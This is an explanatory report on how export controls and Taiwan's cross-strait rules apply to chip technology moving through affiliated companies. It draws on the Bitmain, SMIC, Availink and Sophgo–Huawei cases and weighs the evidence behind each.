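# How Cross-Border Corporate Ties Carry Restricted Semiconductor Technology

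## How export controls treat technology, people and related companies

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers. The United States has used them with growing force since 2020 to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors. Nearly every modern chip depends on American software and machinery, so the US rules also bind companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

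Most of these rules apply to a listed item, a destination or a named company. Chip-making knowledge often spreads in other ways, such as through a joint venture, a subsidiary abroad, a founder with two companies, or an engineer who moves to another employer in the same city. Whether the law covers such a transfer depends on fairly fine details of the rules and on how the chip industry divides its work.

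### Who does what in making a chip

Few companies make a chip alone. A fabless company designs chips but owns no factory. It usually licenses some ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or a graphics unit, from firms like Arm or Britain's Imagination Technologies, which make their money from licence fees and royalties. To design and check the rest, it needs electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a chip's behaviour into a layout of up to billions of transistors. The American companies Cadence and Synopsys are the best-known suppliers.

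The finished layout is a data file that goes to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry uses it to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer. After the foundry processes the wafer, either the foundry or a separate packaging company cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that end up inside a processor.

A designer cannot have another foundry make a chip from the same file. Each foundry gives its customers a confidential design kit for each manufacturing process, with the permitted widths and spacings, electrical models of the transistors and libraries of small standard circuits. The designer works from that kit from an early stage, and the licensed blocks must be proven on the same process. Changing foundries requires a new physical layout, new checks of every block and a new set of masks. The Diplomat's *Unveiling the Remote-Poaching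 Model*, an analysis of how Chinese firms hire Taiwanese chip engineers, concludes that once a Chinese designer has developed an AI chip with TSMC, switching to another manufacturer quickly becomes unfeasible. Governments can therefore apply controls at the foundry. Engineers who already know TSMC's processes are also valuable to a Chinese designer, even if they bring no files with them.

### What US law covers

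The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out which items fall under US jurisdiction. The rules cover everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, which for China is generally 25% of the value, and some foreign-made goods with no American content. Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on its classification, its destination, who will use it and for what.

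"Item" includes technology, which in export law means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product, such as design files, process recipes and know-how. Published information, patents and the results of fundamental research are excluded. The University of Oregon's *Export Controls Definitions* lists three ways to release technology to a foreign national: letting the person read plans or specifications, talking to them about it, and guiding them through practical work. A release inside the United States is called a deemed export. The regulation, in the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so discussing controlled technology in a California office can require the same licence as sending it to Shanghai.

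The foreign direct product rule brings an item made abroad under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it relies on essential equipment that is itself such a product. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an object made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, can still be under US control because of the software used to design it or the machines used to make it. A foundry can hardly avoid the equipment test. The law firm Cleary notes that BIS guidance of December 2024 told companies to presume that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one qualifying US tool.

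This rule has several versions, each of which adds a second condition about where the item is going or who is involved. Some are tied to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties that may not receive controlled goods and technology without a licence. These versions apply to listed parties with a particular footnote beside their name. One of them, which covers chip-making equipment, also applies to any company, listed or not, at a plant that makes advanced logic or DRAM memory chips in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Entity List versions apply only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that such a party is the buyer, a consignee or the end user, or that the item will go into something the party makes, buys or orders.

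A separate control applies to US persons, broadly American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence for certain kinds of support to advanced chip production in China. The US federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, extend this requirement to some chip-making equipment that is not otherwise subject to the American rules.

### The controls of 2020, 2022 and 2023

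In 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule so that foundries abroad needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications group already on the Entity List. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in the third quarter of that year, according to The Diplomat. Because the restriction applied to a named customer, other Chinese designers could still order from the same production lines.

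The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 7 October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, controlled advanced computing chips and computers containing them. It also restricted supplies for chip-making in China, introduced limits on US persons' support for that work, and extended US controls to more foreign-made items involving 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List.

On 17 October 2023 BIS revised the performance test and extended the controls to more destinations. It also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The current text also covers entities whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered in either place.

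The performance test matters for every later case. It uses a chip's "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Cleary gives the threshold for the most tightly controlled class as 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip also has at least 5.92 units of performance per square millimetre of die. Weaker chips fall into a less strict class or outside these controls.

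Policy has loosened as well as tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Exporters still need a licence, but they are more likely to get one.

### Companies that share an owner, a founder or staff

Company law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate persons, and the Entity List has followed that principle. A legally distinct subsidiary that was not itself on the list "was not tainted" by its parent's listing, according to the National Law Review. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that when BIS wanted to restrict two Chinese AI chip designers in October 2023, it listed them and their subsidiaries separately, thirteen entities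 in all. This method is weak because a company can register a new subsidiary in days, much faster than the government can list it.

BIS tried to close the gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listed party's restrictions to foreign companies it owns by 50% or more. The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. Even in force, it would leave out many ties because it depends on ownership rather than influence. If a listed company owned 49% of another company and appointed most of its board, the rule would not cover the second company unless other listed parties owned enough to bring the total to 50%.

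The ownership rule does not cover companies linked only by a common founder. Suppose a founder owns 60% of company A and 60% of company B, and BIS lists A but not the founder. If A owns no part of B, B remains unrestricted, however closely the two work together. Engineers who move from A to B, or work for both, do not count towards the ownership percentage. An outsider might still call A and B one business. This report uses "affiliate" in that broad sense, for companies that share owners, founders or managers or are partners in a joint venture, though very few legal tests are so broad.

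Being a separate legal entity does not entitle B to pass goods on to A. If a supplier knows that A is the real buyer or the end user, the restrictions on A apply even if the invoice names another company. The handover is then diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to a user for whom it was not authorised. Establishing this requires evidence of what the supplier knew. A shared founder justifies suspicion and further questions, but does not by itself prove anything about a particular shipment.

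The ultimate-parent tests in the chip rules depend on where the top company has its headquarters, not on whether it has been listed. They therefore cover a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore from the day it opens. However, they apply only to certain advanced chips and related items, so they do not affect a design house with a Chinese parent if it works on less powerful chips.

### Taiwan's separate controls

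Taiwan's rules apply first to a company and its funding. Every mainland Chinese entity needs government approval before operating in Taiwan, as The Diplomat explains, and most of the chip design companies that investigators have raided lacked it. The requirement applies regardless of how powerful the chip is, so an office that designs a modest chip for a Beijing owner can be illegal in Taiwan even if no American rule applies to anything it makes.

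Taiwan also screens investment in both directions. Many countries review investment from abroad, but few review what their own citizens and companies invest elsewhere, and the United States began to do so only in 2024. Both kinds of screening depend on a recognisable investment, so they can be avoided. A Chinese company can keep its development budget in China and fund its Taiwanese office through informal channels, leaving no inbound investment to review. Taiwanese engineers can take shares in a Chinese venture through a Hong Kong company with almost no capital and stay below the threshold for outbound review. The Diplomat describes raids and criminal investigations as making up for these limits. That seems fair, though it also means that the authorities usually step in after the engineers have started work.

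### An invented example

Lin, a hypothetical engineer, is a Taiwanese citizen who lives in Taipei and works for a small design company registered there. A Beijing company owns the design company and has never asked Taiwan's government for approval. Neither company is on the Entity List. Lin's team uses American EDA software to design an AI chip that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 6,400. The design company orders wafers from TSMC under the rules in force since 19 November 2026.

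None of the US rules in this story apply to Lin. The deemed-export rule covers releases inside the United States, and Lin has not left Taipei. The limits on US persons do not apply to a Taiwanese citizen working in Taiwan. US citizenship would probably make little difference, because those limits centre on chip production in China and TSMC will make this chip in Taiwan. Taiwan requires the Chinese business to get approval, but an investigation of the business will certainly involve its staff.

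The files, however, are the direct product of American design software, and the chip they describe is above the threshold. One clause of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing fits them closely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it covers technology for making a mask, wafer or die when the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The layout is therefore under US jurisdiction before it leaves the office, and emailing the files to Beijing would need a licence. What Lin tells colleagues in Beijing by telephone is harder to classify, because details of the controlled layout are also technology, but Lin's fifteen years of experience in chip design are not the direct product of any software.

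US law applies most firmly to the wafers, which TSMC makes with US equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that advanced chips for a company with a Chinese ultimate parent need a licence. Sending the chips to a warehouse in Malaysia would not avoid this requirement, because BIS reads "for an entity" to include cases where the Chinese-owned company is only the purchaser, directly or indirectly, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. TSMC also has to check the designer under a foundry due-diligence rule that takes into account both the Taipei address and the Beijing parent, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As the exporter, TSMC must obtain the licence. If Lin's employer conceals its owner, TSMC's liability will depend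 largely on what it knew or had reason to know.

The US rules restrict what other people send because the owner is headquartered in Beijing, but they do not forbid the owner to own a design company in Taipei. BIS could later add the owner to the Entity List, but while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, that would not automatically restrict the subsidiary. Taiwan's approval requirement, by contrast, applies to the owner directly, and the owner is in breach of it from the first day of business.

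If the chip were a much weaker camera processor, made on an older process and with a total processing performance of 400, the chip-specific US controls would not apply. With no listed party in the transaction, US law would ordinarily allow the files, and later the wafers, to be sent to Beijing, and Lin's team would gain the same experience of working with TSMC. Only Taiwan's rules would still be an obstacle. Even the stronger chip would have avoided the chip-specific US controls in 2021, before they were introduced in October 2022, and TSMC would mainly have needed to know whether Huawei or another listed company was behind the order.

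### Grades of evidence

Most of what is publicly known about real companies in the same position as Lin's employer falls well short of proof in court, and different kinds of evidence can establish different things.

A court finding or a guilty plea is the strongest evidence. A plea is an admission and normally comes with an agreed statement of facts, but it covers only those facts. A company that admits to certain sales has not admitted to others that journalists or politicians suspect. An indictment remains an allegation until a court has ruled on it.

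BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a trial when it has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities run against US security or foreign policy interests. The published reason is often a sentence or two. A listing is therefore good evidence of what the government concluded and what restrictions follow, but weaker evidence of what the company did.

In a physical teardown, a laboratory opens a processor, photographs the dies under a microscope and compares their structure with known designs and manufacturing processes. This can show with some confidence which foundry made a die, even when the seller says otherwise, but not who placed the order or what the foundry was told about the customer.

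Corporate records, such as company registers, stock exchange filings and annual reports, show who held shares or sat on a board on a given date. They are usually reliable on ownership unless a front company or nominee shareholder hides the real owner. They seldom show whether one firm transferred technology to another.

Reports based on unnamed sources are often the first sign of a case and sometimes the only one. The reporter may have seen documents or spoken to people who took part, but readers cannot verify this, and the sources may have their own interests. Such a report remains an allegation until records, laboratory analysis or official action support it, and it should appear with the company's response.

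## Hiring engineers through companies in Taiwan: Bitmain, and SMIC after it

Bitmain is a Beijing company best known for its Bitcoin-mining machines. In 2018 its founder vowed to challenge Intel, Nvidia and AMD in artificial intelligence chips. The company needed engineers who had designed large processors, and Taiwan has many. Taiwanese prosecutors later alleged that Bitmain hired such engineers through two local companies without government approval, much like the Beijing owner in the invented example.

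Most of the public detail comes from what prosecutors told reporters in 2021 and from Chiang Min-yen, a researcher at the Taiwanese policy institute DSET. Chiang calls the arrangement "remote poaching" because the engineers design chips for a Chinese firm without leaving Taiwan. SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion*, a short summary of his DSET report, describes a year-long investigation supported by the Open Technology Fund, a US internet-freedom organisation. Chiang was also a fellow at SecDev, so the summary is not an independent check on his findings.

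### IC Link, WiseCore and Beijing Jingshi

Bitmain's most direct step was to set up a company called IC Link in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. The Taipei Times (2021), citing local media, reported that IC Link hired 200 research and development engineers in 2018 from design companies such as MediaTek, MStar and Global Unichip. IC Link offered about double the normal local salary, between NT$7 million and NT$11 million a year (roughly US$247,000 to US$388,000). MediaTek responded by warning about aggressive recruitment, according to SecDev.

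According to prosecutors, the hiring began when Bitmain created a new company in China with a Taiwanese engineer as chairman. They said the engineer recruited colleagues from a former employer in Taiwan and formed a headhunting team to set up a research centre there. Lee Pei-ing, president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, had said in 2018 that Chinese competitors usually hired this way, luring away a manager who then recruited the rest. A new office that does this gets people who already know how to work together.

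In 2019 Bitmain spun off Beijing Jingshi. As Chiang explains in The Diplomat, Bitmain provided the money and Taiwanese engineers contributed technology in return for shares, so Jingshi was both a Bitmain subsidiary and a kind of joint venture. Its business was "edge" AI chips, which process data inside a device such as a camera instead of in a data centre. Chinese local governments used the products in surveillance systems for "smart cities". Other Chinese investors included Beijing E-hualu and the phone maker Xiaomi.

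Prosecutors may have meant Jingshi when they referred to a company with a Taiwanese chairman, but they did not name the company. They also said the hiring began in 2018, a year before the spin-off.

WiseCore, in New Taipei City, handled production. Chiang writes that it took over from Bitmain the work of securing capacity at TSMC and managing manufacturing, and SecDev describes a link between Jingshi and WiseCore for placing TSMC orders. Under this model, Taiwanese engineers did nearly all the technical work. They designed the chip, arranged for TSMC to make the wafers, and oversaw packaging and testing. Chiang argues that Taiwan was therefore improving the abilities of a Chinese chip design company as well as exporting chips.

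### Why investment screening did not catch it

Both gaps in Taiwan's investment screening allowed Bitmain's arrangement to go unreviewed. Most of the financing went through Jingshi in China, so there was nothing to review under inbound screening.

Outbound screening missed the engineers because they held their Jingshi shares through a Hong Kong company. Chiang checked Hong Kong's Companies Registry and found that this company had only the minimum capital required to set it up. The engineers got their shares in exchange for know-how, which a threshold based on capital does not measure.

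The registry entry does not show who designed which chip or what WiseCore told TSMC about its customer. Readers depend on Chiang's reconstruction for both.

SecDev names Sophgo, another chip designer, as the most important of Bitmain's affiliates and says these methods helped it keep its access to advanced semiconductor technology. Sophgo sells into the market that Jingshi served. Chiang cites Sophgo's website, which presents smart-city projects in several provinces. He also found that Sophgo supplies AI tools for moderating online content, which are already in use in Beijing, Guangdong, Henan, Qinghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Neither his article nor the SecDev summary traces shares or staff from Jingshi to Sophgo, so this account of Sophgo's origin rests on its tie to Bitmain and the similarity of the two businesses. Sophgo's orders at TSMC later became a separate case.

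### The raids of March 2021 and how the case ended

On 9 March 2021 investigators went to the offices of IC Link and WiseCore and questioned 19 people. How many engineers Bitmain had hired is uncertain. A spokesperson for the New Taipei prosecutors said "at least 100", according to CryptoNewz's *Taiwanese Prosecutors Swoop, Accusing Bitmain of IP Violations*. The Taipei Times reported hundreds over three years. The often-repeated figure of 200 comes from the local press and covers only IC Link, for one year.

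According to prosecutors, the team advertised openly on ordinary Taiwanese job sites, but Bitmain allegedly concealed its ownership of the employer. Prosecutors suspected a breach of the law on relations between Taiwan and mainland China, usually known as the Cross-Strait Act. Article 40-1 of the act contains the approval requirement, which also covers headhunting. The spokesperson said investigators had so far found no evidence of leaked trade secrets.

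The head of WiseCore was released on bail of NT$100,000, and the head of IC Link on bail of NT$200,000. The vice president of a joint venture between the two companies was released on bail of NT$100,000. Bitmain did not respond to the Taipei Times' requests for comment.

The case ended five months later without a trial. *MAC to stiffen rules on talent poaching*, by Chen, Tsai and Madjar, reports that on 23 August 2021 prosecutors deferred prosecution of four suspects and fined them NT$300,000 (US$10,737) each under the Cross-Strait Act. The prosecutors lacked enough evidence for a case under the Trade Secrets Act. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the four had shown remorse and had no criminal records.

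In a deferred prosecution, the prosecutor suspends the charge on conditions, such as a payment, and drops it if the suspect meets them. The four therefore did not plead guilty in court and have no convictions from this case. Their remorse suggests that they accepted some wrongdoing, but no judge tested the evidence or issued a judgment.

Press reports also differed on what the engineers worked on. Prosecutors said in March that Bitmain wanted AI chips, while Chen and colleagues wrote in August that the engineers designed chips for cryptocurrency mining. Bitmain made both kinds of chip, so both accounts may be right. But if many of the engineers worked on mining chips, the case is weaker evidence about AI technology.

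US export controls played little part in the Bitmain case. The raids came before the US chip restrictions of October 2022, and Chiang wrote in 2024 that Bitmain's orders for high-performance chips at TSMC were still outside US controls. He credits the raids with blocking Bitmain's remote use of Taiwanese teams. The raids may well have ended that arrangement, but Bitmain remained a TSMC customer and, according to SecDev, its affiliates continued to obtain advanced technology. The effect on China's chip design was therefore probably smaller than "blocking" suggests.

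### Other companies, other disguises

On the day the Bitmain case closed, prosecutors in Hsinchu charged five people over TWin Advanced Technology. They alleged that the five had accepted more than NT$558 million from Shenzhen Gongjin Electronics, a maker of networking equipment, and disguised it as foreign investment. TWin's registered contact was a Japanese national. Gongjin had earlier tried to register openly, but Taiwan refused because of Gongjin's alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026), which relays an investigation by the news outlet Rest of World.

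The closest parallel to Bitmain is Canaan, another maker of mining hardware. Prosecutors allege that it used a Taiwanese citizen to set up a local company in 2017 and paid US$15.42 million in "service fees" for research, salaries and other costs. They say the engineers used virtual private networks to upload data directly to Canaan's servers in Beijing from 2018 to 2024 (Taipei Times, 2025). This allegation is more specific about what went to China than anything prosecutors said about Bitmain. But if the data consisted of designs that Canaan had paid its own team to produce, uploading it was not theft from another company.

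Taiwan raided ten more Chinese companies in May 2022, just after its legislature increased the penalties for economic espionage, according to Cheng and Grimes in *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching*.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, competes with TSMC, whereas Bitmain buys from it. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry accused SMIC of using a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary. heise online's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years* reports the bureau's allegation that the subsidiary, on paper an ordinary foreign investment, recruited Taiwanese engineers for SMIC. SMIC did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, a Reuters story.

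The bureau's claim remains an allegation, made when it announced its searches. Later that year, Taiwan added SMIC and Huawei to its own export blacklist, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

Prosecutors alleged that a co-founder of Xiaomi had two former executives build a phone-chip operation in Taiwan in 2019, using more than two dozen local engineers and money from a Xiaomi subsidiary in Beijing. Edwards reports that a court convicted both executives in 2024 of operating illegally, and that Xiaomi has not publicly responded. In November 2025, a court document revealed an arrest warrant for Pete Lau, founder of the phone maker OnePlus, over a software unit that prosecutors say had recruited more than 70 engineers. Lau did not respond to Rest of World.

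### Investigations and convictions

The Investigation Bureau announces its searches in batches. The Taipei Times (2024), Space Daily and The Manila Times' *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* (2026) each reported one batch. Lien and Wells report the count of 16 companies for the summer of 2025 in *Taiwan Investigates 16 Chinese Firms Suspected of Poaching Tech Talent*, and Edwards gives the figures for August 2026.

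| Searches | Companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 | 30 | 65 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July–August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

These companies are under suspicion, and the bureau had charged nobody when it announced the searches of summer 2025. One of the 16 cases led to an indictment nine months later, in May 2026, when prosecutors charged an employee of Novosense Microelectronics and alleged that the company had paid its Taiwanese staff in US dollars through personnel firms in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan*. Adding up the rows would also count some companies twice, such as Shenzhen Torey Microelectronics, a designer of display chips that was a target in March 2025 and again in August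 2026.

The bureau told Rest of World that it had completed 166 investigations in six years into technology companies that allegedly hid Chinese ties. Rest of World found judgments in 36 of those cases, all of them convictions for operating without approval. Of the 36 companies, 33 did research and development or chip design. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because Taiwan publishes a case only once a court has ruled. Some of the other cases may still be before the courts, and others may have ended without a trial, as Bitmain's did.

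Edwards also writes that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021 alone, but that figure probably refers to investigations. According to the Taipei Times (2022), a senior bureau official said in April 2022 that about 100 companies were under investigation, seven had been prosecuted since the start of 2021, and 27 had been raided or had their owners questioned.

In March 2025, the Hsinchu District Court acquitted a man accused of helping the Beijing chip designer Availink operate in Taiwan behind a Cayman Islands company (*113年度易字第659號*). Prosecutors appealed, and on 3 February 2026 the Taiwan High Court convicted him and sentenced him to eight months in prison (*114年度上易字第899號*). The High Court found that the head of Availink, whom prosecutors are still seeking, had used the Cayman company in 2015 for a NT$330 million deal to take over the set-top-box business of Sunplus, a Taiwanese chip company.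 The deal gave Availink an existing business, so it did not have to build a team one engineer at a time.

The High Court also stated that Taiwan prohibited mainland companies from investing in chip design research there. TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* says that Chinese companies may operate in Taiwan if they get approval. That may be true of business in general, but the High Court's account suggests that approval was unlikely for chip design. A company like Availink could not have solved its problem by applying, which helps to explain why so many disguised themselves.

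The convictions show how prosecutors prove that a company has a hidden owner. In Hsinchu District Court's *114年度易字第964號*, a March 2026 judgment against a local optoelectronics company, the evidence included a Nanjing firm's web pages, emails, WeChat conversations, health-insurance records and staff income in foreign currency. Tsai and Chung's *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching for China* reports that judges in another Hsinchu case found that some senior people got their jobs only after offices in China had approved them. Such records can establish who controlled an office, but they are much less useful for establishing what technology left it.

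### What hiring does and does not prove

Changing jobs for better pay is lawful, and pay explains much of the hiring. ISDP (2025), a policy brief from a Swedish institute, found that Chinese chipmakers relied particularly on better wages and benefits to recruit Taiwanese engineers. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip designer MicroIP, told Rest of World that offers were often five times the local salary. An engineer may accept such an offer without wanting to help a foreign government or knowing who is paying.

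In 2020, a designer in Hsinchu joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he believed was an American company, for US$120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He gradually noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague and that he was handing his code and designs to people in Nanjing. Investigators raided the company in August 2021 and alleged that it was a front for a Nanjing firm. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned by the bureau, said that some struggled to prove they had no way to check who funded their employer.

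Hui He, who leads semiconductor research in China for the consultancy Omdia, disputes that the hiring by Chinese firms was poaching in any special sense. She told Rest of World that they hired in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States because they needed products and markets, and that Western and Taiwanese chip companies hire in China too. The Chinese government has called the raids politically motivated. Investigators raided VeriSilicon's Taiwanese subsidiary in 2022, and the company is one of the few to have answered in public. Its chief executive, Wayne Dai, said the office did only sales work and had never employed engineers.

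Hui He's argument is a good answer to the claim that hiring is suspicious in itself, but it does not explain the use of Samoan and Cayman companies. A firm that hires openly in a foreign market has no need to pretend to come from somewhere else unless local law would otherwise keep it out, as Taiwan's law does for many of these firms. Someone who thinks that law is too strict can still conclude that the firms broke it.

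Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Rest of World that it is usually clear whether a company has the approvals it needs, but that the threshold for proving trade-secret theft is much higher. His office prosecutes roughly 70% of its cases against Chinese companies for operating illegally and roughly 20% of its trade-secret cases. A conviction for operating without approval does not show whether the company took protected technology.

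Prosecutors use other laws when they think they can prove an attempt to pass on secrets, but they brought no charge of that kind in the Bitmain case. In July 2026 they charged a former TSMC deputy manager under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act with trying to leak the company's core technologies to China, and asked for seven years in prison, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026).

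Valuable knowledge can still move between companies without anyone stealing a file. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* points out that a veteran process engineer knows details of how a leading production line runs that no patent contains. For a foundry like SMIC, this knowledge could be worth more than documents. Bitmain owned the new chip designs its engineers produced, so there may have been nothing to steal. Chiang is concerned with what a Chinese company lawfully learns from such a team, which is almost impossible to measure.

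### Do the penalties deter anyone?

In August 2021, two days after the Bitmain fines, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which oversees relations with China, said it would seek higher penalties. Officials thought the existing penalties were too lenient to be a deterrent, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The four fines totaled NT$1.2 million. That would have paid one engineer for about two months at most, based on the salaries reported for IC Link.

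One recruiter's case supports the officials' account. Lin Chiu-pei received a deferred prosecution and a NT$400,000 fine in 2022 after admitting that he had helped hire engineers for QST, a Shanghai company. Prosecutors allege that within a month he opened another company at the same address, under a friend's name, and continued to hire for QST. They indicted him and two others in 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

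Taiwan amended the Cross-Strait Act in June 2022, and sentences have risen since. In *113年度審簡字第816號*, the Taoyuan District Court applied the old version and gave two people suspended sentences of 50 days' detention each, with a payment of NT$60,000. Under the new version, defendants who confess tend to get three to six months. In April 2026, in *115年度審簡字第68號*, the New Taipei District Court suspended terms of five to six months and ordered payments of NT$280,000 to NT$300,000, about what the Bitmain suspects had paid five years earlier.

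Even a prison sentence that is not suspended may cost the defendant little. In August 2025, in *113年度易字第776號*, the Hsinchu District Court sentenced the head of a company to six months, convertible into a fine at NT$1,000 a day, or about NT$180,000 in total. The company was fined NT$500,000, and the optoelectronics company convicted in March 2026 was fined NT$2 million. Canaan allegedly spent more than 200 times the larger of those two fines on its Taiwanese team. The harshest of these sentences was the eight months in the Availink case, where the defendant had contested the charge.

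Since 2022 the National Security Act has allowed much higher penalties, up to 12 years in prison and fines of up to NT$100 million, for stealing designated critical technologies or transferring them without authorisation. Those penalties do not apply to a company proven only to have lacked approval.

For a large Chinese chip company, the fines are a minor business cost. Raids are more disruptive because they can close an office and scatter a team that took years to assemble. Hui He believes recruitment has slowed in the past three to five years, partly because Taiwan and the United States have tightened their rules and partly because China now trains more of its own chip engineers. The available figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The bureau's caseload has fallen since 2021, but it has not released enough detail to show whether this is because there are fewer violations or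 because it carries out fewer raids.

The risk probably matters more to the people who would do the work. The Hsinchu prosecutors alone have charged nearly 190 people in about 60 cases. After the raid on Blue Ocean Smart System, another small design company approached the engineer who had worked there. He could find out little about who was behind the company and turned the job down.

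## Sophgo's orders at TSMC and the chips found in Huawei processors

Sophgo, the chip designer that grew out of Bitmain's AI business, dealt with TSMC as an ordinary customer. It sold its own processors and was not on the Entity List until January 2025. Huawei was already on the list, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's AI processors, and the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered.

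Sophgo denies any business with Huawei, and no court has ruled on the matter. Published estimates of the number of dies Huawei obtained from TSMC range from two million to almost three million. The case led the US government to change what it expects of foundries.

### What a foundry knows about an order

A foundry knows which manufacturing process a customer has chosen, how large the die is and how many wafers the customer wants. It knows much less about how fast the finished chip will be or who will use it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that followed the Sophgo case, explains that it is difficult to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and that the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file because it contains the customer's business secrets. The foundry therefore relies heavily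 on what the designer declares.

A company can also change a chip's performance after manufacture. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a lawful example. The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia blew tiny electrical fuses on A100 chips to slow their connections, without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The silicon was the same in both products, so a foundry could not have told from the design file alone which of the two a customer meant to sell.

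In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. A foundry that saw this combination had to make enquiries, whatever the customer had declared. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A designer could order a die just under that threshold and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

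*Unveiling Sophgo*, an October 2024 DigiTimes commentary by Li, reports that TSMC asked new Chinese customers for detailed documents on a product's uses and supply chain, especially for computing and radio chips, and turned many of them away. Some of those it rejected then ordered through design-service companies such as Alchip and Global Unichip, which put another firm between TSMC and the user. Such checks are good at catching applicants with an unclear background, but Sophgo had a known affiliate in Bitmain, a catalogue of processors and a plausible market in smart-city systems, so it could have answered most of the questions truthfully.

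The foundry may also never see the finished processor. In an AI processor, packaging joins the dies to their memory. If the customer sends the wafers to a packaging company of its own choice, the foundry does not learn what the final product is or who receives it.

The restriction on Huawei depends on what the foundry knew or had reason to know. TSMC would have refused to supply these wafers to Huawei but had no such automatic reason to refuse Sophgo.

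### The discovery and the denials

In October 2024, TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, one of the processors Huawei sells in competition with Nvidia in China. South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that the chip inside matched one Sophgo had ordered from TSMC. TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department. It immediately stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*, a Dutch summary of Reuters reporting.

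Li writes that Sophgo published a three-point statement in English and gave TSMC an explanation. Sophgo said on its website that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". Huawei said it had not used TSMC to make chips since the US rule change of 2020, and TSMC has said it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year. When the United States listed Sophgo in January 2025, neither Sophgo nor Huawei immediately responded to requests for comment. Alchip, which had no known part in the affair, also denied any involvement with Huawei.

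A year later TechInsights examined several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C, and again concluded that TSMC had made the dies. The memory was an older type of HBM, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A 910C contains two of the compute dies used in the 910B, so Huawei could have built it from stock delivered before TSMC cut Sophgo off, and the finding does not mean that TSMC was still supplying dies in 2025.

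### What the match proves

The teardowns are strong evidence that TSMC made the dies in the processors TechInsights opened. The link to Sophgo is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on comparing the die with a confidential order, and press reports describe the match without publishing the comparison. The later actions of TSMC and the US government suggest that both took the link seriously.

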